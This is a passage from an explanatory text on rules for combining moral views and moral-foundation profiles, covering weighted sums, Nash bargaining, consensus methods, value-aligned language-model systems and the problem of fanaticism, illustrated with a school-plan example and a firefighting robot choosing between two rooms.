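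These results depend on definitions that differ considerably from those in the questionnaires. Avataneo and colleagues acknowledge that their version of Authority leaves out respect for hierarchy and that their version of Loyalty doesn't involve groups. Sanctity differs even more, since in the model it means selflessly doing what would be best if everyone did it. To test the theory on survey data, they measured Sanctity with an index that is high for people who rank democracy and free speech above low prices and order. The index was higher in market-oriented countries. Atari and colleagues' purity scores, which depend partly on attitudes to chastity and swearing, were lower in countries culturally closer to the United States. Although market orientation is not the same as cultural closeness to the United States, the two studies are hardly measuring the same concern.

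The model shows how little behaviour can reveal about a profile. In the example, a player who always cooperates may be acting from Care or from Sanctity, and nothing she does in that game would reveal which. The model therefore doesn't show that a questionnaire could drop four of its six scores.

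## Rules that combine foundation profiles

A foundation profile describes what a person cares about, but it doesn't rate the options in a decision. To choose using profiles, someone must first judge how far each option upholds or violates each foundation. Each profile then becomes a moral view like those in the grant case, with a number for every option. The views will still conflict, so the decision-maker also needs a rule for combining them.

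### From profiles to values

The simplest way to put profiles and options together is a linear model. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses one in a proposed system for keeping AI models in step with a society's changing values. Each option has a score on each of the six foundations in Atari and colleagues' revised questionnaire, from −2 if it strongly violates the foundation to 2 if it strongly upholds it. Each person has a foundation weight for each of the six. The option's value to that person is

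V(X) = w₁ × s₁(X) + w₂ × s₂(X) + … + w₆ × s₆(X)

where *w* stands for the person's foundation weights and *s* for the option's scores. A foundation weight can be negative. Someone with a negative weight for authority thinks worse of a plan because it demands deference.

The model assumes that the foundations don't interact. It doesn't fit a person who cares about loyalty only when nobody is getting hurt, or one who refuses to trade purity for anything else.

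Suppose a school's parents must choose among three plans. Plan X divides help and money equally among pupils, and drops the dress code and the rule about standing up for teachers. Plan Y helps struggling pupils, rewards hard work and sorts everyone into competing houses. Plan Z asks pupils to be loyal to the school, obey teachers without argument and dress modestly. 70% of the parents have a progressive profile and 30% have a conservative one. The foundation weights below are the averages Freedman assumes for two such groups in the present century. The plans and their scores are invented.

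| | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive weights | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Conservative weights | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Plan X scores | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Plan Y scores | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan Z scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

To a progressive parent, Plan X is worth 1.2 for care, 2.4 for equality, 0.4 for flouting authority and 0.6 for flouting purity, for a total of 4.6. The other values are calculated in the same way.

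| | Progressive (0.7) | Conservative (0.3) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 4.6 | −0.6 | 3.04 |
| Plan Y | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.67 |
| Plan Z | −1.4 | 2.8 | −0.14 |

The weighted sum is the expected choiceworthiness formula with population shares in place of credences, and selects Plan X. Plan Y would win if between about 15% and about 48% of the parents were progressive, and Plan Z would win if fewer than about 15% were.

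The school could also average the two profiles first and then value each plan only once. This gives the same totals. If the groups have shares *p* and *q*, and foundation weights *w* and *v*, then

*p* × (w₁s₁ + … + w₆s₆) + *q* × (v₁s₁ + … + v₆s₆) = (*p*w₁ + *q*v₁) × s₁ + … + (*p*w₆ + *q*v₆) × s₆

Multiplying out the brackets on each side gives the same twelve terms. The proof works for any number of people and foundations. A designer who gives a machine the population's average profile is therefore using the weighted-sum rule, which assumes that a foundation weight of 1 means the same for everybody.

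The average profile also hides the conflict. Its value for authority is 0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.07, which looks like indifference, although neither group is indifferent.

Nash bargaining instead uses each group's gain over its worst plan. For the progressives and conservatives respectively, the gains are 6 and 0 under Plan X, 2.8 and 2.9 under Plan Y, and 0 and 3.4 under Plan Z. Only Plan Y has a product of gains above zero, so it wins if the school must pick a single plan. If lotteries are allowed, the weighted Nash solution is a 44% chance of Plan X and a 56% chance of Plan Y. The progressives then gain 4.2, the same as under the random dictator, while the conservatives gain about 1.6 instead of 1.0. The average profile isn't enough to find the Nash solution, because the product depends on each group's gain.

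### Where a foundation weight has its zero

Changing the zero point of each view's values doesn't affect which option a weighted sum selects, but changing the zero point of the foundation weights can. Adding a constant to all of a person's foundation weights raises each option's value by that constant times the option's total score over the six foundations. These totals are 1 for Plan X, 3 for Plan Y and 4 for Plan Z, so the plans' values rise by different amounts.

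If every parent's foundation weights were higher by 1, the weighted sums would be 4.04, 4.67 and 3.86, and Plan Y would win. If the weights were higher by 2, Plan Z would win. The questionnaire's scale has no true zero, so before using the scores in this model, somebody has to decide which answer means a weight of zero, perhaps the lowest answer or the midpoint. This decision has no obvious moral content, but it could change which plan the school chooses.

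A habit of agreeing with every statement has the same effect as moving the zero, and it favours plans that uphold many foundations at once. Subtracting each person's average, as we did for Egypt and Japan, removes this effect but isn't neutral either. The conservatives' average is about 0.62, and subtracting it from all six foundation weights lowers Plan Y's value to 0.45 and Plan Z's to 0.33. The conservatives then seem to prefer Plan Y, although they ranked Plan Z first before the correction.

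### Simulated juries from three centuries

Freedman's system avoids comparing the strength of different people's foundation weights by having people vote. Doubling all of a person's foundation weights doesn't change her ballot, but moving the zero point can change her ranking. The votes also don't reflect how much is at stake. If the conservatives' foundation weights were ten times as large, the weighted sum would switch to Plan Y, but no ballot would change.

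Freedman tested four voting rules on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each century's population is a mixture of two groups, with some variation between individuals. In the sixteenth-century population, 75% are traditionalists, whose average foundation weights are 1.2 for authority and purity and −1 for equality. Freedman set these numbers by hand, so they are assumptions about the past.

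The system estimates each person's foundation weights from a small number of choices between pairs of answers to moral questions, much as it would have to with real people. On new questions, the estimated weights rank two answers in the same order as the true weights 86% to 91% of the time.

Juries of 30 then ranked ten answers to each of three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman used four voting rules to pick a winner from the rankings. Plurality voting picks the answer with the most first places. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. The other two rules were the Borda count and Copeland's method, which picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests. Freedman drew each jury at random 200 times and recorded which answer won most often.

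When all the jurors came from one century, the same answer won most often under all four rules in 7 of 9 cases. With jurors from all three centuries, this was true for only 1 of 3 questions. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant-runoff voting selected the answer that the sixteenth-century juries favoured, while the Borda count and Copeland's method selected the twentieth-century juries' answer. This is probably because the sixteenth-century jurors formed a bloc, which helps an answer get first-place votes, while the twentieth-century answer was more acceptable as a second or third choice.

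Freedman suggests that the choice of rule may matter more when jurors are more diverse. The results support this only in part. The twentieth-century jurors' rankings hardly correlated (0.08 or 0.09, where 1 means identical rankings), but the rules agreed on all three questions. In both cases where the rules disagreed for a single-century jury, the jurors were from the twenty-first century, and their rankings correlated at 0.49 and 0.40. The jurors' average disagreement therefore doesn't predict whether the rules will diverge. It probably matters more whether many jurors rank the same answer high but few rank it first. Three questions are too few to settle this, and Freedman draws no general conclusion about when the rule matters.

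A jury also goes out of date. Freedman would recruit new jurors in every period and drop those recruited more than a fixed number of periods ago. If the jury covers the last five periods, its members' answers are two periods old on average, so the jury lags behind the population by at most twice the largest change in values possible in one period. A longer window allows more jurors but makes their answers older on average. In the school example, the equivalent choice is how long parents should keep a vote after their children leave.

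### A consensus profile between the median and the midpoint

Instead of voting on options, a group could look for a consensus profile and let it decide. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, propose a family of methods for this with a single adjustable parameter, *p*. Their value systems contain judgements of how well actions serve each value as well as priorities among values, but the method is the same for any list of numbers. If person *i* has influence *a*ᵢ and gives the number *x*ᵢ, the consensus is the number *c* that minimises

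*a*₁ × |*x*₁ − *c*|^*p* + *a*₂ × |*x*₂ − *c*|^*p* + … + *a*ₙ × |*x*ₙ − *c*|^*p*

When *p* is 1, the consensus is the median. Moving *c* slightly to the right brings it closer to everyone on the right and equally far away from everyone on the left, so the total keeps falling until half of the influence lies on each side. When *p* is 2, the consensus is the weighted mean, because the sum of squares is smallest where the weighted gaps above and below *c* balance. As *p* grows, the largest gap increasingly dominates the sum, and the consensus approaches the midpoint between the two most extreme people, regardless of how much influence each person has.

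Lera-Leri and colleagues call the *p* = 1 end of the range utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and the other end egalitarian. The name "utilitarian" can mislead, because in the linear model, maximising the weighted sum of people's values means following the mean profile, which corresponds to *p* = 2. At *p* = 1, if a majority of people have identical profiles, the consensus is their profile.

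With two groups, the consensus mixes their profiles in the same proportions on every foundation. This makes it easy to work out the recommendation to the school for each *p*.

| *p* | Weight of the progressive profile | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | **4.60** | 1.40 | −1.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | **3.04** | 1.67 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.60 | **2.54** | 1.76 | 0.26 |
| No upper limit | 0.50 | **2.00** | 1.85 | 0.70 |

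Plan X wins in every case. Even the egalitarian consensus recommends it, though it is the plan conservatives like least, because the rule treats the two profiles equally without considering who gains or loses from the decision. Treating profiles equally evidently does not guarantee fairness to the people who hold them. A parent who wanted to protect the worse-off group would compare the groups' gains from each plan and choose Plan Y.

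In their main illustration, Lera-Leri and colleagues used survey data from 34 European countries. They measured each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of its citizens who call religion important. This measure is crude, but they only wanted to show how the method works. When each country's influence was proportional to its population, the consensus preference for religiosity was 0.444 at *p* = 1 and 0.580 at the egalitarian end, where 0.5 is indifference. The second figure is the midpoint between Georgia, at 0.94, and Czechia, at 0.22, so the other 32 countries could have held almost any views in between without changing it.

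Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, narrow the reversal to between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3. The consensus favours permissiveness at *p* = 2, where religiosity is 0.495, and religiosity at *p* = 3, where it is 0.521. If all countries have equal influence regardless of population, the consensus favours religiosity at every *p* they report.

They also used the method on 795 residents of a Dutch municipality, whose rankings of five values they estimated from a consultation on energy policy. At *p* = 2, cost-effectiveness came first and protecting nature second, with leadership, cooperation and self-determination nearly tied behind them. At the egalitarian end, all five values tied, because a value ends up third, midway between first and last, if even one person ranks it first and another ranks it last. A rule that fully protects people with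 outlying rankings can therefore leave a large group with no priorities.

At the other end of the range, *p* = 1, the consensus can hide which reasons are common. The researchers recorded a 1 if a resident saw a given value as a reason for a given policy and a 0 if not. For 45.2% of residents, leadership was a reason for the municipality to take charge of the energy transition. Because that is less than half, the consensus at *p* = 1 was 0, as it was for every other combination of value and policy. The egalitarian consensus was 0.5 for every combination. Only intermediate settings of *p* preserved any information about which reasons were common.

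Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to calculate the consensus at both extremes of *p*, then check which of the two is closer to the consensus at their proposed *p*. The consensus went from being nearer the majority to being nearer the outliers at around *p* = 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data, so the same *p* can be nearer the majority in one group and nearer the outliers in another. This check shows what a given *p* does, but not which *p* a decision-maker ought to use.

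In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) suggest *p* = 1 for groups whose members mostly agree, and the egalitarian end for cases where a minority has a lot at stake, such as people who need ramps instead of stairs. Values in between could correct for a survey that rich people answer more often than poor people. They also criticize Lera-Leri and colleagues for not studying their method's formal properties, which makes it hard to know what to use the method for.

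Their more basic worry is about combining people's different interpretations of a value. Suppose two people both put security first, but one thinks it calls for widespread gun ownership and the other for strict gun control. The consensus will also put security first, but with an interpretation halfway between theirs that neither would accept. The same could happen with purity if one parent means chastity and another means clean food. Abia and colleagues suggest looking instead for the value system that leads to decisions as close as possible to those people would make on their own values. That would at least focus on the three plans, which are what the school's parents actually disagree about.

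### Models that answer for one foundation each

*Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (Dognin, Rios and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines foundations when it writes answers to moral questions. The paper starts from the linear model. Each user has a moral profile with one number for each foundation, and the ideal answer has the highest total score across the foundations, weighted by those numbers.

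One method uses five copies of a language model, each trained on a single moral foundation with a classifier that judged whether an answer conformed to it. Training raised the share of answers that conformed to the care foundation, for example, from 74.7% to 96.7%. Another model then reads the user's question, the five answers and the user's profile, and writes a final answer. It learned to do this from about 91,000 examples, each with a reference answer that a person had revised.

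Training rewarded this last model for reproducing the reference answers, so it combines foundations in whatever way best matches those answers, without multiplying or adding anything by a set formula. It might give purity a lot of weight in a question about funerals and almost none in one about tax, even for the same user. That is realistic, and a fixed list of foundation weights can't do it. But nobody can inspect how the model combines foundations or prove, for instance, that it will never choose an answer that is worse than another on every foundation.

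A method that lets context affect the weights can violate the weak Pareto condition, as Szabo and Modgil (2026) show in *Accounting for Context*. They argue that we should consider, for example, whether an agent can predict the effects of its actions, since consequentialist views assume it can. An invented example shows how the violation can occur. Option A is worth 10 on a consequentialist view and 4 on another view, while option B is worth 9 and 3, so both views prefer A. But if A's effects are hard to predict, the consequentialist view might get a weight of 0.2 when we assess A and 0.8 when we assess B. The totals are then 5.2 for A and 7.8 for B, so the method ranks B higher.

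Szabo and Modgil describe the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when we combine the groups. They take it to show the limits of rules that ignore context. One could also conclude that the unpredictability belongs in the value estimates instead of the weights, since a consequentialist who is unsure what A will do can lower her own estimate of A's value. The problem doesn't arise if the weights vary between questions but are the same for all the options within a question.

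Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, also train one model for each of the five original foundations, but they combine the results with explicit formulas. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each model answers the question, and another language model splits the five answers into single moral claims, such as "promoting intelligence should be prioritized".
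2. The system forms every possible pair of claims, and a classifier scores each pair on the five foundations.
3. Formulas combine the five sets of scores and select the best pair.
4. A language model turns the selected pair into an answer.

These rules treat each foundation as a voter. Averaging a pair's five scores is the linear model with equal foundation weights, and averaging its five ranks amounts to a Borda count. Two other formulas weight each foundation by how much its scores differ from the others'. The system applies all four formulas to every set of two or more foundations, which makes 104 combinations, and keeps the five most distinctive. It repeats this for up to six rounds, or until the five it keeps are nearly alike, and then averages their ranks.

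These calculations don't use any person's profile, so the outcome is a balance among foundations, not a compromise among people. The weighting is also hard to interpret morally. It compares how steeply the foundations' scores fall from first place to last, regardless of which pairs are in those places. Suppose care gives three pairs of claims 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, while authority gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The two foundations disagree completely, but their measured diversity is zero. A distinctive foundation also counts for more when the system averages scores and for less when it averages ranks, because the first formula multiplies by the diversity measure and the second divides by it.

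### What similarity to a reference answer can show

Wu and colleagues evaluated their system with BERTScore, which measures how closely a text matches a reference text in wording and meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The references were human-revised answers to 11,375 questions. The full system scored 0.9098, compared with 0.8663 for the best of the five single-foundation models, the one for loyalty.

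| Method | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| All five answers merged whole | 0.8621 |
| Best single-foundation model | 0.8663 |
| A later version of Dognin and colleagues' system | 0.8754 |
| A random pair of claims | 0.8827 |
| The pair of claims that the formulas select | 0.9098 |

A pair of claims drawn at random beats every individual model and the earlier system. It accounts for more than a third of the improvement over the loyalty model, without using any rule for combining foundations. The reference answers are short and usually contain only one or two moral ideas, so brevity alone raises an answer's score. When the full system used two pairs of claims instead of one, its score fell to 0.8936. The formulas do seem to help, since pairs selected with them score better than random pairs, but the improvement is in closeness to the reference answers.

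Closeness to a reference answer is weak evidence of a good compromise. "You should obey your father even when he is wrong" and "You should not obey your father when he is wrong" share nearly all their words but give opposite advice. Each reference also resolves the question in one way, which a parent with a different profile might reject. To find out whether a combined answer treats several moral views fairly, one would have to show it to people who hold them. Wu and colleagues say that human evaluation will be essential and that BERTScore doesn't capture every aspect of value alignment.

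*Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-agent system and Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) describes an earlier version of the system and compares the formulas directly. Averaging ranks scored 0.8847 and averaging scores 0.8831, a difference too small to recommend either as a moral rule. On a stricter measure, based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, the best formula scored only 0.169. That version also compared the candidate claims with the reference answer and kept the closest one, which would be impossible in a real conversation because there is no reference answer.

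### When a language model does the scoring

All these methods need someone or something to judge how far each option upholds each foundation. People can do this for three school plans, but a system that answers millions of questions will probably use a language model. The model's moral leanings can then affect the result, even if the group's profiles are accurate and everyone accepts the rule.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 language models to rate how wrong 116 briefly described acts were, from 0 to 4. A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the same acts, which include a student copying a classmate's exam answers (fairness) and an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year (loyalty). On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than the Americans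 did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong. The gap was widest for loyalty.

For almost every company, the differences were larger for its more capable models. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones may have different leanings. Kirgis also had only one human sample to compare the models with, and could not tell which stage of training caused the gap.

Suppose a model with such leanings scores the school's plans at half what they should get on loyalty, authority and purity. Plan Z's scores on those foundations become 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The conservatives' foundation weights haven't changed, but the calculated value to them is now 1.4 for Plan Z and 1.95 for Plan Y. The system would record that they prefer Plan Y and cast their votes for it, and an audit of the profiles and the voting rule wouldn't detect the error.

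This example goes a little beyond the evidence. Kirgis asked the models how wrong an act was, and the answer depends both on how far the act violates a foundation and on how much weight the model gives that foundation. A model that gives little weight to loyalty might still identify disloyalty accurately when asked only about that. Asking a model to score each foundation separately, and having people with different profiles check a sample of the scores, is therefore safer than asking it for an overall moral verdict.

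Language models also draw on fewer values than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasons that commenters and models gave for their judgements on 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, but only 35.2% of those that people mentioned. When nearly all the commenters agreed, the models came close to the human split between "right" and "wrong". On the most divided dilemmas, the share of favourable judgements from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. Prompting the models with sets of values drawn from people's reasons considerably improved the match. Without such a correction, a model's scores are least reliable on the questions where people disagree most, which are the ones that call for a combining rule.

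## Unlikely views with very high stakes

Even when all the scores are accurate, maximising expected choiceworthiness can let a view that almost nobody holds outweigh all the others, because large enough scores make up for its tiny weight. Philosophers call this fanaticism. It is hard to say when fanaticism is a fault, because we often want a less likely view to prevail when the stakes are higher according to that view.

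Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. She likes vegetarian food and only slightly prefers the taste of meat. It seems sensible for her to go without meat, and few people would call her a fanatic. They contrast her with Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't feel anything. But Heiyau has read that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time, which is more than a billion for every human. Her credence that they suffer is tiny, but not nearly small enough to cancel out those numbers. She devotes almost all her time, money and energy to relieving insect suffering, even though she is still almost sure that the project is worthless.

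However, deferring to a moral view with a low weight isn't always fanatical. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also think that someone who is almost certain of consequentialism, the view that only results matter, is arguably right to balk at killing one person for a somewhat greater good. She still thinks there is a small chance that such killing is forbidden, and if it is, it is a very grave wrong.

### A robot between two burning rooms

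*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) describes a small firefighting robot that reaches a smoke-filled hallway five minutes before the human firefighters and has time for only one of two rooms. Through the open door on the right, it sees a collapsed person who will die without help. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home, so going left would save two people on average. Utilitarianism favours the left room. The robot's version of deontology, an ethics of duties, favours the right because it includes a near-absolute duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger.

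| | Weight | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

Each moral view's weight reflects how many of the people the robot serves support it. The robot goes right, even though nearly all of them support utilitarianism, which favors the left room. The left room is better by only 1 under utilitarianism, while the right room is better by 9,000 under deontology, so the robot goes right unless deontology's weight is below about one in 9,000.

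Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism in terms of dominant sets of views. A set is dominant if the final ranking would stay the same without any of the other views, and those other views on their own would produce a different ranking. Dominance alone can be harmless. For example, if two views of equal weight disagree by equal amounts, a third view with a weight of 0.01 may reasonably break the tie. So they call a rule fanatical only if, whatever the options and initial views, we can add views with a total weight of at most *k* that form a dominant set. The smaller the *k* for which this holds, the more fanatical the rule. If it holds for every *k* above zero, they call the rule Pascalian, after Pascal's wager.

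They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian. Suppose the robot starts with utilitarianism alone, which puts the left room ahead by 1. A new view with a weight of one in a million can send the robot to the right room by putting that room ahead by a million. The general proof works for any number of options. It adds a view that ranks them in a different order, with steps larger than any difference between their existing totals, and divides those steps by the view's weight. Multiplying by the weight then restores the steps to full size. No weight is too small for this, because there is no limit on the numbers a view can assign.

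Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst score, is Pascalian too, because it ignores weights. It also sends the robot to the right, because −1,000 is better than −10,000. But its choice depends on the lowest scores, not on high stakes as such. If deontology had scored the rooms at 1,000 and 2,000, both of the worst scores would have come from utilitarianism and the robot would have gone left.

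### Trimming the extremes

A few extreme values can distort an average, and Szabo and colleagues borrow two remedies from statistics. The trimmed mean sorts the views' scores for an option from lowest to highest, drops views with a total weight of up to *k* from each end, and adds up the remaining scores in proportion to the views' weights. With *k* at 0.1, deontology is dropped for both rooms and the robot goes left. The rule avoids fanaticism only for weights up to *k*.

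Trimming as much as possible gives the weighted median. This is the score where the views that rate the option higher hold at most half the total weight, and the views that rate it lower also hold at most half. The medians are −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot again goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule is not fanatical at any weight below one half.

The median achieves this by ignoring stakes whenever one view has more than half the weight, as they acknowledge. In the grant case, the night shelter would still get the grant even if the bed nets were worth 40 million on View 2. The median can also miss a Pareto improvement, such as Jane's switch from foie gras to risotto. Jane has most of her credence in a view that rates the dishes equally, so their medians tie.

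Both remedies need more information than expected choiceworthiness does, because they sort scores from different views into a single list. Suppose three views with equal weights score one option at 4, 0 and 1, and another at 0, 3 and 0. The medians are 1 and 0, so the first option wins. If we add 100 to both of the first view's scores, the medians become 1 and 3, and the other option wins. Expected choiceworthiness favors the first option in both cases.

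The trimmed mean, like My Favourite Theory, depends on how we count views. With *k* at 0.1, a view with a weight of 0.11 keeps all its influence, because the rule drops only whole views. If we count it as eleven versions with a weight of 0.01 each, the rule drops ten of them. Szabo and colleagues suggest that moderate trimming is probably the best compromise between considering weights and considering stakes, but they don't say where the cut-off should be.

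### The same two rooms under Nash bargaining

If we measure gains from each view's worst outcome (−2 on utilitarianism and −10,000 on deontology), the weighted Nash solution is a lottery with a 99% chance of the left room and a 1% chance of the right. Multiplying deontology's numbers by a million would not change the lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining is less prone to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness is. But a different disagreement point can still give an unlikely view complete control.

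Let the likely view have weight *p*₁ and the unlikely view *p*₂, and suppose there are only two options, which the views rank in opposite orders. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the gaps between the options on each view. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be what each view gains over the disagreement point if the unlikely view's favourite is certain. Now replace that certainty with a small chance *t* of the other option. The likely view's gain rises by a proportion *tg*₁/*r*₁, and the unlikely view's gain falls by a proportion *tg*₂/*r*₂. After weighting, the change does not raise the Nash product if *p*₂*g*₂/*r*₂ is at least as large as *p*₁*g*₁/*r*₁, or in other words if

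*p*₂/*p*₁ ≥ (*g*₁/*r*₁) × (*r*₂/*g*₂)

Raising the chance of the other option can't help either, because each further increase gives the likely view a smaller proportional gain and the unlikely view a larger proportional loss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give this as the condition for the unlikely view's favourite option to be chosen outright.

For example, suppose the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, and on each view its own favourite is worth 1 and the other option 0. If the disagreement point is worth −200 on the likely view and 0 on the unlikely one, *r*₁ is 200 and the other three quantities are 1. The right-hand side is 0.005 and the left-hand side is about 0.0101, so the unlikely view's favourite is chosen for certain. More generally, if the disagreement point is worth −*D* on the likely view, the unlikely view's favourite has a probability of 0.01 × (*D* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. This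 probability is 1% when *D* is 0, 50% when *D* is 49, and 100% when *D* is 99 or more.

The likely view loses because failed bargaining would be so bad for it that the difference between the two options hardly matters by comparison, not because the stakes are high on the unlikely view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are unsure whether this condition holds in the real cases that worry people. It doesn't hold for the robot if the default is that the robot stays in the hallway, which is one natural choice. Staying there might be worth −3 on utilitarianism, for three expected deaths, and −10,000 on deontology. The right room's chance would then rise only from 1% to 2%.

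### What normalisation gives up

Rescaling both views to the same range also makes the robot go left, by 0.99 to 0.01. So does rescaling them to equal variance. But in the choice between meat and vegetables, both methods favor eating the meat. They make the diner's slight preference in taste count as much as the difference between an innocent meal and cannibalism, so the view with 60% of her credence determines the choice.

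Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that normalisation avoids fanaticism only by making the rule insensitive to stakes, and that this drawback is too serious to accept. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this drawback by normalising only views that are not comparable, but fanaticism returns where views are comparable.

Szabo and colleagues assume that the robot's views are comparable and say that we can't normalise the difference away. They argue that some moral rules are meant to have overriding importance, such as the ban on torture in international law, which holds whatever the consequences. MacAskill and colleagues don't claim to have completely solved the problem, but they think it can be solved.

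### Adjusting the weights to the circumstances

Szabo and Modgil adjust the weights instead of the scores. In their version of the story, the robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room holds scarce insulin, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. Saving the insulin does the most good only if the blockade continues, and the robot has too little computing power to predict that reliably. They therefore multiply utilitarianism's weight for the left room by 0.1 and rescale the weights to add up to 1, which lowers utilitarianism's weight from 0.6 to about 0.13.

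Szabo and Modgil leave open whether such adjustments would reduce fanaticism or make it worse. In the original two-room case, they could do either. If we multiplied utilitarianism's weight by 0.1 because nobody knows whether the residents are at home, deontology's weight would rise from 1% to about 9%. If the circumstances instead led us to multiply deontology's weight by 0.1, it would fall to about 0.1%, still about nine times what it needs to decide the matter. Szabo and Modgil never let an adjustment reduce a view's weight to zero, so a view with high enough stakes would still decide the matter.

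### Is fanaticism a fault?

The case of the person who balks at killing makes it harder to object every time an unlikely view decides a choice because its stakes are high. Suppose she has 5% credence in the prohibition on killing, and killing is at least 20 times as bad on that view as the good lost by not killing is on the other view. The rules then give the following results for her, the diner and the robot.

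| Rule | Robot | Meat | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Right room | Refrain | Refrain |
| Trimmed mean, *k* = 0.1 | Left room | Refrain | Kill |
| Weighted median | Left room | Eat | Kill |
| Equal range or variance | Left room | Eat | Kill |
| Nash, from the worst outcomes | 99% left | 60% eat | 95% kill |

Only expected choiceworthiness gives the cautious answer in both of the last two cases, but it is also the only rule under which 1% of the weight is enough to send the robot right. We could lower the trimmed mean's cut-off to 0.04, which would spare the victim and still send the robot left. But the prohibition on killing might have a weight of only 3%, in which case we would have to lower the cut-off again, and we have no basis in the facts of the killing for deciding how low it should go.

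MacAskill and colleagues point out that tiny probabilities cause the same problem when the uncertainty is about facts. Heiyau's case supports this, since whether insects feel anything is at least partly a factual question. If she is certain that all suffering counts equally, she has only one moral view, so there is nothing to trim or normalise, and helping the insects still has the highest expected value.

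However, moral uncertainty can't borrow a painless solution from factual uncertainty, which has the same problem. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows this with a story. You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

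A theory is reckless, in their terms, if it ranks any sure benefit below an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite one. A theory is timid if, in some cases, no increase in the size of a benefit can make up for even a slight drop in its probability. Any theory must be one or the other unless it denies that "better than" is transitive. If a theory is never timid, we can start with a sure benefit and repeatedly lower the probability slightly, each time making the benefit large enough that the new gamble is better than the last. We can continue until the probability is as small as we like. By transitivity, the final gamble is better than the sure benefit, so the theory is reckless.

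Timidity has strange consequences. The most natural way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit. On that view, if enough good lives had existed in remote galaxies, the world might be close to the limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would have hardly any value. The trimmed mean is also timid, but with an abrupt cutoff. With *k* at 0.1, the robot goes right if deontology has a weight of 10.1% and left if it has 10%, and at 10% no increase in deontology's stakes would change the robot's choice.

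Recklessness is no easier to accept. A reckless agent can face a gamble that she prefers to every one of its possible results, so whatever she won, she would give it up to play again. She would also prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any finite benefit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly everything on research into infinite benefits, even as it grows more certain that the research will fail.

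Someone who follows Harsanyi's axioms can be forced into recklessness even if she favours timid views. Under his theorem, her overall ranking is a weighted sum, with a positive weight on every view in which she has some credence. If one of those views puts no limit on value, the sum has no limit either, so she must be reckless. Baker uses the same reasoning against the suggestion that moral views should assign only bounded values. On total utilitarianism, for example, each extra happy life adds as much value as the last, and few people can rule that view out completely. Beckstead and Thomas accept that one could instead take the result as an objection to using expected utility for moral uncertainty.

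Philosophers disagree about which drawback to accept. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* finds it extremely counterintuitive to pass up saving a moderate number of lives for research that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) defends preferring a tiny chance of trillions of blissful lives to saving one life for certain. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post replying to Beckstead and Thomas, treats decision theory as a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that we can then put aside. Heiyau can put it aside and simply decide to keep her savings, but the robot's designers have to replace it with another rule.

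The dilemma shows that avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks, and for one person's credences they may outweigh the benefits. Groups have a further reason to avoid it. Szabo and colleagues argue that a society is unlikely to trust a machine that can ignore what most of its members believe. If the robot goes to the right because of a view held by 1% of the people it serves, the other 99% have no say, whereas a person who acts on a hypothesis she gives 1% credence overrides nobody else. The 99% could regain influence by reporting larger numbers of their own, but the robot's choice would then depend on who exaggerated most.

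## Splitting, lotteries and how the choice is framed

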